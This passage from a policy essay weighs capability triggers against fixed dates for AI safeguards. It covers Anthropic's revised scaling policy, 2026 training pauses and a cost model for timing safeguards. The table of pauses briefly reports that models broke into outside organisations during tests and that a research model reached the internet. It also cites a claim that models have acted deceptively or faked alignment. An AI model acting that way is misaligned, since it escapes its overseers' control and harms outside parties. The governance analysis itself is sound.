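Lawmakers can base triggers on inputs instead. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's proposal for a US law covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Developers know before a training run how much computing power it will use, so this kind of trigger can give warning before the model exists. But computing power is a rough guide to danger. Anthropic expects the amount needed for a dangerous model to fall, and it eventually wants to move to capability thresholds.

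Another option is to check every large training run, whatever the model's capability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. This approach needs no capability threshold, but somebody still has to judge whether the documentation is convincing.

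Vague wording can also make a trigger fail. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a commitment people might have written in 2020, to pause if AI seemed deceptive or pretended to be aligned. It argues that models have now done these things, or nearly, and that companies should therefore pause. Its triggers were chosen with hindsight, so the post doesn't show that any company broke a promise. But it shows how easily people can get used to behaviour they might once have treated as a red line.

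### Triggers that developers control

A developer can change a voluntary capability trigger before reaching it. Anthropic had pledged to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

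According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic turned some future protections, including a demanding security standard, into recommendations for the whole industry, but did not weaken any protection it already had. It now also publishes reports on its overall risk, along with a non-binding list of safety goals.

Both companies nevertheless held back some work later in the year. Anthropic described its August pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

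| Company and time | What it held back | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical |
| Anthropic, August | External hacking tests and riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models had broken into outside organisations during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models, until 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
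| Anthropic, November to January | The first stage of training a new model, for at least six weeks | No specific incident |

A capability threshold contributed to only one of these pauses, and that pause also followed an attack. Incidents are easier to recognise than capabilities, but the first incident comes without warning, so incidents make poor triggers for safeguards against irreversible harm.

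The pauses show that a company will sometimes slow down alone, at least briefly. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The same competition led Anthropic to drop its pledge, so a trigger that requires a long pause probably has to bind a company's rivals as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore proposes legislation that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and would place independent evaluators inside the companies. OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce its thresholds.

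Such a law relies on adequate protections existing when a model reaches the threshold. Zvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe competent operation and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If nobody knows how to make a superhuman system safe, the trigger leads to an indefinite pause, and Amodei considers pausing AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

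Calendar dates don't depend on measuring capabilities, so a law takes effect on time even if a developer misreads a test or never runs one. A finance ministry can also budget for it in a particular year. Legislators can postpone a date, as the EU did, but they have to do so in public. With triggers, however, nobody pays for a safeguard before it is needed, and no deadline passes uneventfully and discredits its supporters.

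### Build by a date, switch on by a trigger

A government can combine the two by building a response by a fixed date and activating it when a trigger is met. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) illustrates why the response has to be built first. It examines a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release, but would let developers release them anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI already had enough staff and tools to evaluate models on time.

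The date for building the response still needs a quantile. Let S be the date when the trigger fires, which nobody knows in advance, and d the date when the response is ready to switch on. Each year on standby costs e, and each year of delay after the trigger fires costs L. Suppose also that the warning lasts just long enough to switch the response on. The same derivation as before then gives

P(S ≤ d) = e / (e + L)

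With a capability trigger, policymakers don't have to forecast when to activate a response, but they still have to forecast when it must be ready. That deadline is earlier than the one for a safeguard without a trigger, because a safeguard costs less to keep on standby than to operate and because the trigger should fire before the capability arrives.

The licensing system in the staged schedule had a cost ratio of 2, so its target was the 33% quantile, which is July 2029 on Kokotajlo's January forecast. If keeping the system on standby costs a fifth as much as full operation, the ratio rises to 10 and the target moves to the 9% quantile, around October 2027. If the trigger fires seven months before arrival, the system has to be ready by about March 2027. On Ord's forecast, the date moves from 2034 to about 2028.

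The next table compares the expected losses from three designs, measured in years of unnecessary full operation. It assumes Kokotajlo's January forecast, three years to build the response and seven months of warning. It leaves out losses after 2050 and doesn't account for whether a government could still meet the best dates.

| Design | Late year costs 2 | Late year costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| In operation from the best date | 6.2 | 7.4 |
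| Built only after the trigger fires | 4.4 | 19.6 |
| Built by the best date, switched on by the trigger | 1.5 | 1.6 |

If being a year late is only twice as bad as being a year early, waiting for the trigger is better than a fixed date, even though the response is always 29 months late. A fixed date could mean running an unnecessary licensing system for decades. If being a year late is nine times as bad, waiting for the trigger is by far the worst choice.

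The combination does best in both columns only because the table assumes the trigger never fails. Suppose a failure would cause a single irreversible loss as bad as 100 early years. Operating the safeguard from the start of 2026 has an expected burden of 8.4 early years, compared with 1.7 for keeping it on standby. The combination is then better only if the trigger fails less than about 7% of the time. If the loss is as bad as 1,000 early years, that limit is below 1%.

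The measurement problems of 2026 make it hard to justify that much confidence in any capability test. A light safeguard against permanent loss of control, such as a reporting duty, is therefore probably better if it starts on a fixed date than if it waits for a trigger. A halt to AI development does far more harm for each year it starts too early, so fewer early years would equal the harm of the same catastrophe, and a trigger can be worth using even if it fails fairly often.
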